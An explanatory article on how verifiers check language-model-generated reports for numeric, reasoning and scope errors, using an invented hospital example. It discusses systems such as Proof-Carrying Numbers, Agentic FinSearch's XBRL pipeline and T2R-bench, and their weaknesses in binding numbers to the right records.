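# Checking generated text by type of error: numbers, reasoning and limits on advice

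## Three kinds of error and the checks that look for them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a table of figures or a long document into readable prose within seconds, which is useful to hospitals, banks and statistical offices. But the prose reads equally well when it is wrong. In a report on hospital admissions, for example, a figure may differ from the hospital's records, a stated cause may be unsupported, or the text may tell doctors what to prescribe when the system's job was to count admissions. Checks exist for all three kinds of error, but a program that catches one kind will often miss the others.

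The *source record* is the table, database, filing, guideline or study that a generated text is supposed to reflect. A *claim* is one statement in the text that someone can judge right or wrong by itself; a single sentence often contains several. The *verifier* is the program or model that marks each claim as passing or failing. It can be a few lines of code or a second language model instructed to look for mistakes.

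A verifier without a source record has only its general knowledge to rely on, which severely limits it. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) tested whether language models could find factual errors in Japanese newspaper articles without looking anything up. The researchers planted most of the errors by swapping a word or a number. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, was correct on 78.7% of the words it marked, but it found only 38.8% of the wrong ones. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of those two shares, which is high only when both are high) was 52.0%. On 147 real errors that the newspaper had later corrected, the score dropped to 16.9%. Wrong units and misplaced orders of magnitude were comparatively easy to find, because a record human body weight of "635 g" is obviously absurd. A wrong number of a believable size is harder to notice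 without a source. The test used human-written Japanese, so the percentages may not carry over to machine-written English, but believable errors are probably hard to detect there for the same reason.

### A hospital report and its record

An invented example shows what a verifier is up against. A hospital holds the following record:

| Entry | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 412 | 388 |
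| Falls | 9 | 6 |
| Risk assessments completed | no entry | 240 |
| Handrails | none | fitted from 20 June |

A language model receives the record and writes: "Admissions fell 5.8% to 388. All 388 risk assessments were completed. Falls halved, from 9 to 6, because of the new handrails. Doctors should lower sedative doses."

Those four sentences contain seven claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
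| Admissions fell 5.8% | Right: 412 − 388 = 24, and 24/412 = 5.8% |
| June admissions were 388 | Right |
| All 388 risk assessments were completed | Wrong: the hospital completed 240 |
| Falls went from 9 to 6 | Right |
| Falls halved | Wrong: they fell by 3 out of 9, or one third |
| The handrails caused the drop | Unsupported |
| Doctors should lower sedative doses | Outside the job of a monthly report |

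A good verifier would reject the last two claims as well as the two plain mistakes, so four of the seven count as wrong in scoring.

Dividing the text into claims takes some judgement. Someone could count "Falls halved, from 9 to 6" as a single wrong claim, which would change the total. The risk assessments raise a similar problem. Replacing 388 with 240 corrects the number but leaves the word "all", which the record doesn't support because the hospital has not written down how many assessments were due.

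### Precision, recall and miss rate

*Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are truly wrong. *Recall* is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags. The *miss rate* is the share of accepted claims that are in fact wrong. (Some textbooks use the last name for one minus recall, which is a different quantity.) As fractions:

- precision = claims flagged and wrong / all claims flagged
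- recall = claims flagged and wrong / all wrong claims
- miss rate = claims accepted and wrong / all claims accepted

Readers of the finished text should care most about the miss rate, the share of accepted claims that are wrong. It depends on the language model as much as on the verifier. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong claims and also flags 40 right ones in every thousand claims it checks. If the model makes 50 wrong claims per thousand, the verifier catches 40 and passes 10. It accepts 920 claims, so the miss rate is 1.1%. If a worse model makes 400 wrong claims per thousand, the same verifier catches 320 and passes 80. It accepts 640 claims, so the miss rate is 12.5%. Recall is the same in both cases and precision rises from 50% to 89%, even though the miss rate is more than ten times as high.

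Improving the writer's input can therefore lower the miss rate without changing the verifier. *Input Matters* (2025) reports an example from model-written summaries of NBA basketball games. Supplying the play-by-play data in a structured format instead of plain text cut the error rate of one model, Llama, by up to 69%.

Precision and recall also tend to trade off, since a verifier that flags only the clearest errors will raise few false alarms but miss many errors. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) compared twelve language models as verifiers and found that those ranked higher in a public rating of chatbots flagged errors with higher precision but lower recall. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are long out of date, but the reason for reporting both precision and recall still applies.

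All of these measures require someone to have already identified the wrong claims. Thomson (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, proposed that screened human workers mark the errors in computer-written basketball summaries, so that developers could test cheaper automatic measures against their markings. The reliability of such markings depends heavily on the material. For *Input Matters*, a second annotator re-marked nine of the 180 summaries and agreed with the first at an F1 of 0.89. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marking errors in the longer summaries reached only 0.20 when both the place and the type of error had to match, and 0.34 when only the place did. Annotators can presumably settle most disagreements by checking a log of basketball plays, while other sources leave more to personal judgment. With either kind of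 source, a low recall figure can partly reflect unreliable human markings.

### Numeric checks

A *numeric cross-check* compares a number in the text with the value in the source record. The cheapest version just searches the record for each string of digits. This sounds like a straw man, but engineers have built it. Roychowdhury, Krema and colleagues (2024), in *ERATTA*, describe a system that answers questions about a company's carbon, energy and water tables, with five automatic checks on each answer. The number check gives a score of 1 when

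numbers(R) ⊂ numbers(D)

where R is the response and D is the data that the system has retrieved. In words, every number in the answer must occur somewhere in the data.

On the hospital report, that test compares the numbers in the text (5.8, 388, 388, 9 and 6) with those in the record (412, 388, 9, 6, 240 and 20). Only 5.8 is missing from the record, so the search flags 5.8%, even though that figure is correct. It passes the second 388 because the record contains 388 as the number of admissions. It can't check "halved" because the word contains no digits.

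The search wrongly flags one correct claim and accepts six others, four of which are wrong. Its precision is 0 out of 1, its recall is 0 out of 4, and its miss rate, the share of accepted claims that are wrong, is 4 out of 6, or 67%. An editor who trusted the search and deleted the flagged claim would have raised the share of wrong claims in the report from 57% to 67%.

Roychowdhury and colleagues pair the number check with a direction check, which compares the increase or decrease in the question with the one in the answer. That kind of check would also pass "halved", since falls did go down. Over 500 variants of 60 questions, the answers averaged 89.09% on the number check, the lowest of the five scores. This pass rate doesn't show how many of the passing numbers referred to the right thing.

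The hospital example may be a little contrived, but the same pattern appears in real summaries. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had language models summarise 1,000 annual reports of American companies, then looked for numbers that appeared in a summary but not in the report. Claude 2.0 produced between two and three of these per summary. About 86% of them came from simple operations such as rounding, subtracting or calculating a rate of change, and a digit search would flag every one.

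The lead author also checked the numbers in summaries of 20 reports by hand. The most common error was a real number in the wrong context, like the second 388. A summary might, for example, turn 75 million in profit into 75 million in debt. This affected 2.4% of the numbers from Claude 2.0 and 3.3% of those from GPT-4. Invented numbers made up 0.8% of Claude 2.0's numbers and none of GPT-4's. These rates come from one annotator and models from 2023, so they shouldn't be treated as current estimates. But a digit search is designed to catch invented numbers, and these models more often misplaced real ones.

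Better numeric checks exist for each of the three failures. *Recomputation* calculates a figure again from recorded values, and it confirms the 5.8%. *Binding* links a number in the text to the record entry it is meant to report, and it shows that the second 388 is wrong. For "halved", the checker must first translate the word into a ratio of one half. Recomputation then gives two thirds, so the claim fails.

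Any such check also needs a rounding rule that, for example, accepts 5.8% and rejects 5.9% when the exact fall in admissions is 5.825...%. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes PROVE, a system for checking clinical trial reports, which lists its tolerance alongside the expected value, the observed value, and the row and column of the source. Its fixed rules cover counts, percentages, denominators and totals, among other things. The denominator rules would be useful to the hospital, because nobody recorded the denominator that "all" refers to.

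### Consistency checks

Suppose someone corrects the arithmetic, so the sentence reads "Falls dropped by a third, from 9 to 6, because of the new handrails." Every figure now matches the record, so recalculating them would find no error, but the claim that the handrails caused the drop is still unsupported.

The problem is the word "because", which makes this a *causal claim*, a statement that one thing brought about another. The record gives very little support for it. The handrails were there for at most 11 of June's 30 days, and the six falls are undated. The monthly total would be the same whether all six happened before 20 June, which would make the handrails look effective, or afterwards, which would make them look useless. June also had fewer admissions. At May's rate, its 388 admissions would have produced about 8.5 falls, which accounts for a small part of the drop. The numbers are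 also very small. If the risk of falling had not changed, fifteen falls scattered at random over two equal months would split 9–6 or more unevenly about six times in ten.

A *consistency check* tests whether a claim follows from, contradicts or goes beyond stated facts and rules. The handrail claim goes beyond them, but would contradict them if the hospital had fitted the handrails in July. A verifier told to reject only what the record contradicts will accept the claim, while one told to accept only what follows from the record will reject it. The stricter verifier will also reject sensible remarks that the record neither confirms nor contradicts.

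*Evaluative claims*, which use judgements such as "strong", "stable" or "improved", also belong to this family. They depend on both facts and a standard. If the report had stated that patient safety improved in June, a verifier would need the falls figures and a rule for how large a change counts as an improvement. Hospitals might disagree about whether a drop from nine falls to six is an improvement or noise.

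This kind of checking overlaps with numeric checking, since two numbers can each match their own table and still contradict each other. PROVE compares related tables, listings and figures with one another and with earlier versions. It also tests whether counts of side effects fit their hierarchy. For example, the number of patients with one particular side effect cannot exceed the number with at least one side effect.

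### Scope rules

The sentence "Doctors should lower sedative doses" contains no figure and describes nothing that happened in May or June. It might be good advice, since sedatives can make patients unsteady. A consistency check would probably stop it because the record does not mention sedatives. If the record also included the ward's prescriptions and a guideline that recommends lower doses after a fall, the advice could follow from the stated facts, but it would still be wrong for an automatic monthly report to issue it.

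The sentence breaks a *scope rule*, which limits what kinds of advice a system may give, to whom, or under what conditions. *Evidence-Bounded Mental Health Reasoning from Heterogeneous Speech Protocols* (2026) describes a system with such a rule. The system estimates a mental-health risk score from speech and writes a structured report. A validator then removes claims that refer to kinds of input the system never received, disallows conclusions about a person's history of symptoms when the person only read a set text aloud, and blocks diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and unsupported clinical recommendations. Only the last of these checks enforces a scope rule in the strict sense, since the first two concern what the evidence can support.

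The validator removes or rewrites an offending claim and records the reason, but it cannot touch the risk score. If r is the original report and r′ the repaired one, then

score(r′) = score(r).

The designers did this so that tidying the report could not change the measured accuracy of the predictions. The equation also shows that a scope check can miss a wrong score, because a report can contain one and still stay within its permitted limits.

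For a scope check, the verifier needs to distinguish recommending an action from reporting one, which a list of forbidden words would do badly. "Doctors should lower sedative doses" is easy to recognize as advice. "The falls figures may warrant a look at sedative prescribing" is softer but has much the same effect. "The pharmacist lowered sedative doses in June" contains nearly the same words as the first example but gives no advice.

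### The basketball test of 2021

Some of the early controlled evidence that detection depends on the type of error comes from basketball, and it is by now history. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, ran a contest for checkers of basketball reports written by pre-ChatGPT systems. Human annotators listed 622 mistakes in 30 reports, judging them against the real world and not only the game data. Recall varied enormously by category:

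| Category | Four automatic checkers | Human with software highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 21–78% | 86% |
| Name | 0–75% | 92% |
| Word ("out-scored") | 1–51% | 68% |
| Context (true but misleading) | 0% | 75% |
| Not checkable | 0–50% | 24% |
| Other | 0% | 0% |

All four automatic checkers missed the same 84 mistakes. Errors in plain numbers made up 8% of those 84, compared with 33% of all the mistakes. Faulty comparisons between teams were far more common.

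Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, later gave six language models a similar task, using texts about weather, phones and football. The model with the highest F1, o3-mini, had a recall of 29% and a precision of 39% against crowdworkers' markings. But those markings were also poor, and when the researchers inspected a sample from each group, they accepted 45% of the crowdworkers' markings and about half of the models'. The models wrongly marked some correctly rounded figures as errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), newer models still agreed with people more on common categories of error than on rare ones.

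## Official statistics: tying each number to a record

Searching for matching digits doesn't distinguish the hospital's 388 admissions from 388 risk assessments, and this problem is much worse with official statistics. The World Bank publishes yearly figures on growth, health, schooling and much else for most countries, so nearly any plausible number is correct for some country, year and measure. Finding a number somewhere in the database is therefore almost no evidence that the text uses it correctly.

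Binding avoids this by comparing each number with a single entry. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, published in September 2025 by Aivin Solatorio of the World Bank's development data group, describes a protocol for binding numbers in chatbots that answer questions about data.

Many such chatbots already look up figures before they answer, but a language model can retrieve the right figure and still write a different one. Solatorio cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model an altered drug dosage, and the model sometimes "corrected" it to another value. A citation might make this worse, since the reader would see a real source beside a number that the source doesn't contain.

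### From the database to the screen

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The language model requests the figure from a database, which returns an entry with seven parts:

c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v, u, m⟩

The first part is an identifier, a short code for this entry. The indicator is the quantity (here, annual GDP growth), the entity is the country and the time is the year. The recorded value is v, its unit is u, and m holds other details, such as the dataset version. Solatorio calls the whole package a "claim", but "entry" is less confusing because the package belongs to the source record, not the generated text.

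In the demonstration in the paper's appendix, the database returned Philippine growth for 2024 under the identifier 0328, with a value of 5.69201612823412. The instructions to the model required it to wrap every number from the database in a tag with the matching identifier. A tagged number looks like this:

`<claim id="0328">5.69</claim>`

Before the answer appears on screen, the verifier finds each tag, looks up the identifier and compares the tagged number with the recorded value. A number that matches gets a check mark, and one that doesn't gets a warning. Numbers without a tag appear as plain text.

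The verifier is a short program inside the display software, so the language model does not control which numbers get a check mark. If the model types "verified" after an invented figure, the verifier ignores the word, and the sample code also strips out any marks the model has put inside a tag. A tick typed into the surrounding text could still fool a hurried reader, so the real mark needs to look different from anything the model can type. Developers can also replace the language model without changing the verifier. Checking each number takes only one lookup and one comparison.

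### Four ways to match

Whether 5.69 matches 5.69201612823412 depends on the *policy*, the rule for how close a number must be. Let x be the number in the text, converted to the unit of the entry. Solatorio defines four kinds of match:

- Exact: x = v
- Rounded to d decimals: round_d(x) = round_d(v)
- Alias: x × s = v for some permitted scale s, such as 1,000 for "thousand"
- Tolerance: v − max(δ, ρ|v|) ≤ x ≤ v + max(δ, ρ|v|), and the text includes a permitted qualifier such as "about"

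In the last rule, δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a margin proportional to the recorded value. The rule uses the larger one. A policy can permit several kinds of match, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them.

The demonstration used the exact policy. The model wrote that growth was 5.69%, and the verifier attached a warning because the recorded value was 5.69201612823412. This was a false alarm, since the figure was correctly rounded, as growth figures normally are. Solatorio suggests that exact matching suits drug doses, while a statistical agency might allow growth figures to be rounded to one decimal.

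Rounding is the obvious remedy, but the formula has a flaw. It rounds both the recorded value and the number in the text, which gives these results for the Philippine entry:

| Number in the text | Exact | Two decimals | One decimal | Zero decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | no | match | match | match |
| 5.7 | no | no | match | match |
| 5.74 | no | no | match | match |
| 6 | no | no | no | match |
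| 6.4 | no | no | no | match |

At zero decimals, a growth rate of 6.4% gets a check mark because 6.4 and the recorded value, about 5.7, both round to 6. A rate of 5.4% is closer to the recorded value but is rejected because it rounds to 5. The two-decimal policy is too strict, since it rejects 5.7, the official figure as Solatorio reports it.

A better rule would round only the recorded value, to as many decimals as the text shows:

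x = round_d(v), where d is the number of decimals in x

This accepts 5.69, 5.7 and 6, and rejects 5.74 and 6.4. The data provider would still have to set a minimum number of decimals. Solatorio's introduction describes a model that reports Philippine growth as 6% instead of 5.7% as an example of the errors the protocol should prevent. A later example verifies 6 against 5.7 because the policy there allows rounding to whole numbers. Both treatments are defensible, and whether 6 counts as an error depends on the policy.

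Large amounts of money cause a different difficulty. The sample instructions to the model give the Philippines' GDP in 2020 as 361,751,145,451.597 dollars. A journalist would write "$361.8 billion", which fails both the exact test and the alias test, because 361.8 times a billion is about $49 million too much. Rounding to any number of decimals won't remove a gap of that size, so only the tolerance rule can accept the figure. A 0.1% margin permits a gap of about $362 million, so "about $361.8 billion" passes, but "$361.8 billion" without the "about" still fails. A developer who wants ordinary newspaper prose would need a rule that first changes the scale and then rounds.

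With the fixed margin δ, the verifier can accept a number with the wrong sign when the recorded value is close to zero. If growth was 0.02% and δ is 0.05 percentage points, the verifier would accept anything from −0.03% to 0.07%, including "about −0.02%", which turns slight growth into a slight contraction.

Who chooses the policy also matters. In the paper's definition, a tag can name a policy, so a system that applied whatever policy the model wrote there would let the model's output set the margin of error for its own numbers. In the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, a later blog post by Solatorio, the policy comes with the data instead. That seems safer, and the data provider is also more likely to know how many decimal places its figures support.

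### What the theorems guarantee

Solatorio states several theorems about the verifier. The soundness theorem is that if a number gets a check mark, at least one entry matches it under the policy. The fail-closed theorem is that a number stays unverified if it has no valid identifier, if its identifier refers to an entry that doesn't exist, or if it fails the policy. The completeness theorem guarantees a check mark for any properly tagged number that matches.

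These results follow almost immediately from the definition of the verifier, and the proofs are only a sentence or two long. The README in the World Bank's code repository, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, nonetheless lists "Formally verified" as a feature. In computer science, that phrase usually refers to a detailed proof, often machine-checked, about a program or a precise model of it. Solatorio's proofs are sketches about an idealised verifier, so they can't rule out bugs in the published code.

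The soundness theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because its guarantee depends on how a match is defined. Solatorio concludes from it that no fabricated value can receive a check mark. But under the zero-decimal policy, 6.4 matches the Philippine entry, so the reader sees a check mark beside a number that nobody recorded, even though the theorem holds.

The paper also reports that relaxing a policy never removes a check mark, which is true if relaxing means permitting additional kinds of match. But many developers would take it to mean rounding to fewer decimals, which can remove one. For example, if the recorded value is 5.648 and the text correctly gives 5.65, the two match at two decimals. At one decimal, the usual rule for halves turns 5.65 into 5.7, while 5.648 becomes 5.6, so the verifier flags the number. Rounding only the recorded value would avoid this too.

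### The right number for the wrong country

A developer can repair the rounding rule with one line of code. The more serious gap is in the binding. Suppose a user asks about the Philippines and then about Indonesia, and the model writes:

"Indonesia's economy grew by `<claim id="0328">5.69</claim>`% in 2024."

The verifier looks up entry 0328, finds 5.69201612823412 and, under a two-decimal policy, adds a check mark. The entry includes the country and the year, but none of the four matching rules uses them, so the reader sees the Philippine growth rate apparently verified as Indonesia's.

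The sample code in the paper works the same way. It stores the country, date, indicator and value of each entry, but the checking function takes only the identifier and the text inside the tag. The word "Indonesia" is outside the tag, so it has no effect on the result.

The published software doesn't appear to have closed this gap. The README for version 0.1.2 of the core package, reproduced by Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/core* in February 2026, shows how to store an entry with its value, country and date. It lists functions for finding tags, comparing numbers under a policy and adding marks, but none for comparing the country or year with the sentence. This is good evidence but not proof, because a README can lag behind the code. Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/data360* describes a companion package for the World Bank's Data360 database that loads the entries from every data request in a conversation, so an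 entry from the earlier question about the Philippines would still be available when the user moves on to Indonesia.

The protocol catches some mix-ups. If the model takes the number from the Philippine entry and the identifier from the Indonesian one, the values will normally differ and the verifier will show a warning. The verifier won't catch the error if the number and identifier both come from the same wrong entry. This is probably the easier mistake to make, because the two arrive together and a model that reads the wrong row is likely to copy both.

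In the hospital report, if the model tags the 388 in "All 388 risk assessments were completed" with the identifier for risk assessments, the verifier compares it with 240 and flags it. If the model uses the identifier for admissions, the false sentence gets a check mark. The protocol improves on a digit search, but it depends on the model choosing the right identifier. Solatorio has not published an error rate for the identifiers, so it is unclear how many of the misplaced numbers that Cao and colleagues found in summaries of annual reports the protocol would catch.

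The unit check has a similar weakness. The verifier is supposed to convert the number to the entry's unit before comparing the two. But in the sample instructions, the tag closes before the word "USD", and the sample code doesn't store a unit. If the model wrote "pesos" after the Philippine GDP figure, that code would still treat the numbers as a match.

In a similar error in the demonstration, the model wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although nothing in the database entry describes the figure as a projection. A sensible rounding policy would replace the warning with a check mark, even though the sentence would still present a recorded figure as a forecast.

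A careful reader can catch the Indonesian error by moving the cursor over the mark, which in Solatorio's design shows the details of the entry, but few people will do that for every number. Software could also check that the country and year in the entry appear in the sentence. This would work for "Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% in 2024", but not for "Its economy grew by 5.69% that year", where the verifier would have to work out what "its" and "that year" refer to. Sentences that compare two countries would also be difficult, since both names appear.

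### Missing tags and wrong entries

The protocol checks only the numbers that the model tags, and the model may not tag every number as instructed. Its coverage therefore depends on *tagging recall*, the share of numbers from the database that the model tags. Solatorio writes that early experiments produced "reasonable recall" and that the question needs further work, but gives no figure. The project's website and user guide don't give one either, so there is no published basis for estimating how much of a typical answer the protocol covers.

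The fail-closed theorem would still hold if tagging recall were low, since an untagged number never gets a check mark, but readers would have to check many numbers themselves. For example, an answer might contain twenty numbers, of which the model tags twelve. Suppose all twelve match their entries and two of the other eight are wrong. A reader who relies only on the check marks has twelve correctly copied numbers and no answer to part of the question. A reader who ignores the marks has an answer in which one number in ten is wrong, just as they would without the protocol.

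Readers may well ignore the marks, because a missing mark is easy to overlook and many numbers never have one. In "growth was 5.69% in 2024", for example, the year normally has no tag, although a wrong year would be a serious error. Solatorio lists how people respond to the marks as a subject for future research.

Figures that the model calculates, such as the 5.8% fall in hospital admissions, also go unmarked, because Solatorio leaves totals and ratios to future work. The World Bank's user guide for its chatbot, *Data analysis (Data360)*, advises readers to confirm the definitions behind such figures.

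The protocol can't detect an error in the source record, a limit Solatorio acknowledges. If a clerk types 56.9 instead of 5.69 into the database and the model copies it, the reader sees a check mark beside the wrong growth rate. The paper also proposes adding digital signatures to the entries, which would show who published a figure and whether anyone altered it afterwards. They wouldn't show whether the figure was correct when it was published.

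Revisions create a milder version of the same problem. Statistical offices often change GDP figures for years after first publishing them, so a number can be right when the chatbot displays it and out of date a year later. The seventh part of an entry can record the dataset's version, which at least lets people find out which figure the verifier used.

### Checking company filings after the answer

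In Solatorio's protocol, the model receives an identifier with the data and has to keep the two together while it writes. Agentic FinSearch, a research assistant from the open-source finance project FinGPT, instead works out afterwards which record entry a number refers to. It does this for the accounts that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with what it measures, the period it covers and its unit.

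Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* describes three stages. The first turns a statement such as "Apple's Q3 2024 gross profit was $28.3 billion" into six fields: the company, the accounting concept, the period, the unit, the context (for example, one division of the company) and the value. The software searches the official list of labels for American accounts and selects one as the accounting concept, so it can't invent a label, though it can select the wrong one. The second stage uses the fields to find the reference value in a filing, and the third compares that value with the one in the statement.

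The user starts the check by clicking a "Validate" button below the finished answer. Each claim then gets one of four verdicts. "Verified" means the number matches the filing, and "Mismatch" means it differs, by an amount the software shows. "Skipped" comes with a reason and means the software couldn't make the comparison, perhaps because it lacks the filing or the units are incompatible. "Not Applicable" covers measures that don't make sense for the company. A bank, for instance, typically doesn't report current assets as a separate total, so it has no current ratio to check. The last two verdicts are more informative than a missing check mark, because the reader learns that the software tried to check the number and why it couldn't.

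A value counts as verified if it differs from the filing by no more than

max(0.0001 × |v|, 0.005)

where v is the value from the filing. The second term is the largest error that rounding to two decimals can cause, which suits a current ratio such as 1.77. For large sums the first term takes over, and it is strict. If a filing gives total assets of $100.4 billion, the margin is about $10 million, so "$100 billion" would be a mismatch. Unlike Solatorio's tolerance rule, this one doesn't require a word like "about".

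For percentages, the rule depends on how the software stores them. If it stores a gross margin of 44.13% as the fraction 0.4413, the allowed error is half a percentage point and "44.5%" passes. If it stores the figure as 44.13, the allowed error is 0.005 percentage points and even "44.1%" fails. The documentation's formula for gross margin produces a fraction, so the looser reading is probably correct.

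### How the binding errors differ

The two systems tend to fail in opposite ways. Suppose a sentence about Microsoft gives Apple's gross margin. If FinSearch correctly fills in Microsoft as the company, it finds a different margin in Microsoft's filing and reports a mismatch. Solatorio's verifier would accept the equivalent error if the number and the identifier both came from Apple's entry.

If the sentence is correct but FinSearch selects the wrong accounting label, such as operating income instead of gross profit, it compares a correct number with the wrong entry and will probably report a mismatch. Wrong bindings in FinSearch will therefore often cause false alarms, which are annoying but which the user can at least investigate. In Solatorio's protocol, a wrong binding is more likely to produce an unwarranted check mark.

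Reporting periods are a likely source of such errors, because companies end their financial years at different times. The three filings that come with FinSearch all cover financial year 2023, which ended on 30 June for Microsoft, 30 September for Apple and 31 December for Tesla. A sentence about Microsoft "in 2023" could mean the financial year or the calendar year, which overlap by only six months. Solatorio's method avoids this ambiguity when the model uses the right identifier, because the identifier refers to one exact period, but the sentence itself may still mislead the reader.

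FinSearch's advantage is smaller in practice than this comparison suggests. In the current version, the assistant uses a special tool to report its own claims. The "Validate" button checks those reports, and no second language model reads the answer. An assistant that has confused the two companies could report Apple's margin under Apple's name while writing "Microsoft" in the sentence. The check would compare Apple's margin with Apple's filing and return "Verified", repeating the Indonesian error. The software also can't check a claim that the assistant doesn't report, and the button doesn't appear if the assistant reports no supported claims.

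A more independent check would derive the six fields from the finished sentence, as the description of the first stage implies. The binding would then no longer depend on the assistant's own account of what it meant, though reading the sentence could introduce new mistakes.

### Use in 2026

Both systems were in limited use by the middle of 2026. The World Bank's *Data360 Chat*, an architecture document dated 18 May 2026, describes a chatbot that lets the bank's staff search for indicators, retrieve figures and draw charts. The chatbot runs on Microsoft Azure and uses the Proof-Carrying Numbers packages in its chat interface. The bank also offers the underlying software to other organisations, with the number checks optional.

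Outside use of the protocol seems to have been small. Pkg Stats listed 84 downloads of the companion package for Data360 in May 2026. On its project website, the World Bank suggests uses in financial reporting, medical statistics, law and education, but it doesn't name any organisation that has adopted the protocol in these fields.

The World Bank describes the check marks in its *Data AI Chatbot* less cautiously on the software's home page than in the user guide. On the home page, it promises "No more guessing whether a statistic is 'real.'" In the guide, it explains that a verified number is typically one returned by a data request, and warns that the marks are not a legal or audit sign-off. The guide's description is closer to what the software can support. A user who takes the home page literally might not think to check whether the figure belongs to the right country.

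As of June 2026, FinSearch's public documentation describes the pipeline as in production, but with coverage of only the three filings from Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. The pipeline checks only the gross margin, the current ratio and whether the balance sheet adds up. It marks claims about any other company or period as "Skipped", including the documentation's own example of Apple's gross profit in the third quarter of 2024.

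The developers plan to add an online index of filings that would extend the check to every company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They then aim to cover at least 80% of the claims in answers to 24 financial questions. Agentic FinSearch had not yet measured this coverage. A claim will count as covered if the three stages produce any verdict, so the software could reach the target even if many of its verdicts were wrong.

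## Reports from tables: recalculating totals, percentages and changes

Solatorio's protocol leaves calculated figures unmarked, because no single database entry contains them. Reports written from spreadsheets consist largely of such figures, including totals, averages, shares and changes. To recompute one, a verifier has to decide which entries the figure covers and which operation was used on them. Those two decisions are most of the difficulty, because the arithmetic is trivial for a computer.

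Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *T2R-bench*, tested 25 language models on this kind of writing. Their benchmark contains 457 real tables from sources such as statistical offices and industry associations, 252 in Chinese and 205 in English, with 910 requests for reports about them. One of the reports they reproduce, by the model Qwen2.5-72B, describes seven stock movements handled by two employees. Here are its main figures, with the correct ones in brackets:

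| | Stock in | Stock out | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Jing | 91 (101) | 74 (74) | 17 (27) |
| Li Kaihua | 369 (368) | 200 (205) | 169 (163) |
| Total | 460 (469) | 274 (279) | 186 (190) |

Eight of the nine figures are wrong, but they are consistent with each other. For example, 91 + 369 = 460 and 460 − 274 = 186, and every other row and column also works out. The averages match too. The report gives Wang Jing 30.33 incoming items per movement, which is 91 divided by 3. A reader who checked the arithmetic without the table could find no errors.

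### Turning a sentence into a calculation

The benchmark's numeric check goes back to the table, in four steps:

1. Software searches the report for sentences that contain digits.
2. A language model turns each group of such sentences into a question, such as "What was the total incoming quantity in the movements Wang Jing handled?"
3. Three code-writing models each write a Python program that reads the table and calculates the answer.
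4. A language model looks for an answer that at least two programs share, counting numbers as equal if they round to the same value. It then compares this answer with the original sentence and gives a score from 0 to 1.

For Wang Jing, the programs should return 101, 74 and 27, but the report has 91, 74 and 17. The scoring instructions don't define partial credit, so getting one of the three numbers right might earn a third of a point or some other amount. A numeric score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the numbers are right.

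The programs read the table file directly, which is a big advantage of this design. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that its report on income levels used data from 102 countries, when the correct number was 217. Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of the table was cut off because it was too long for the model's input. A program that counts the countries in the full file would catch the error, but a second language model reading the same shortened table probably wouldn't.

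The check discards a question if the programs fail or no two of them agree. This keeps broken programs from counting against the report. But difficult calculations presumably cause more disagreement, so the score may depend too much on simple lookups. The researchers don't report how many questions they discarded.

The check also discards a question if the agreed answer is 0, presumably because a program that finds no matching rows often returns 0. Suppose the hospital had no falls in July and its report claimed twelve. All three programs could correctly return 0, and the check would discard the answer that shows the report is wrong.

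### What the scores measure

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest numeric score, 53.5%, and the lowest score among the 25 models was 34.1%. The benchmark also has a language model grade each report for general quality, including its reasoning, style and completeness. DeepSeek-R1's two scores varied very differently with the type of table:

| Type of table | Numeric score | General quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single table | 74.6% | 90.2% |
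| Several tables | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Complicated layout | 53.4% | 89.1% |
| More than 50,000 cells | 28.4% | 89.6% |

The quality score hardly changes while the numeric score falls by more than half, so a high grade for general quality is very weak evidence that the numbers are right. The lowest numeric score is partly due to shortened input, because the largest tables average almost 12 million cells and no model could have read them whole. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model that can run code on the file would probably do much better.

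Zhang and colleagues also compared their scoring with human judgement. Six people graded reports by five of the models and by human writers on 50 of the questions. The human and automatic scores had a high correlation of 0.908. But this figure is for the average of three criteria (numeric accuracy, general quality and coverage of important points), so it doesn't show how well the numeric check alone agrees with people.

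The automatic scores listed for the five models match their scores on the full benchmark to two decimals, so the published comparison may be between automatic scores on 910 questions and human scores on 50. Human-written reports received 96.5% from people but only 89.3% on the automatic criteria, a larger gap than for any model, which suggests that some good reports score too low on those criteria. A check that ranks writers correctly could still be poor at finding the wrong sentences in a report, and the researchers give no precision or recall for that task.

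### Checking a paper against itself

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring recall, because it tests automatic reviewers of scientific papers on errors the researchers planted themselves. It describes a reviewer called Skepthical that has a separate module for numbers. The module has no outside table to consult, so it looks for numbers in the paper that contradict one another.

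Two language models from different companies read the paper and list numerical statements to check. For each statement, a model must copy at least eight consecutive words from the paper, give the number exactly as printed and choose one of eleven kinds of check. These include row and column totals, percentages that should add up to 100, ratios, differences, rounded values, and agreement between the abstract and the main text.

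The software keeps a statement only if both models give the same passage, number and kind of check. It then gives a third model the passage but not the reported number, and that model has to find the same number in it. Finally, a Python function does the arithmetic. People can test these functions in advance because they don't change from paper to paper, unlike the programs in Zhang's benchmark, which models write anew for each question.

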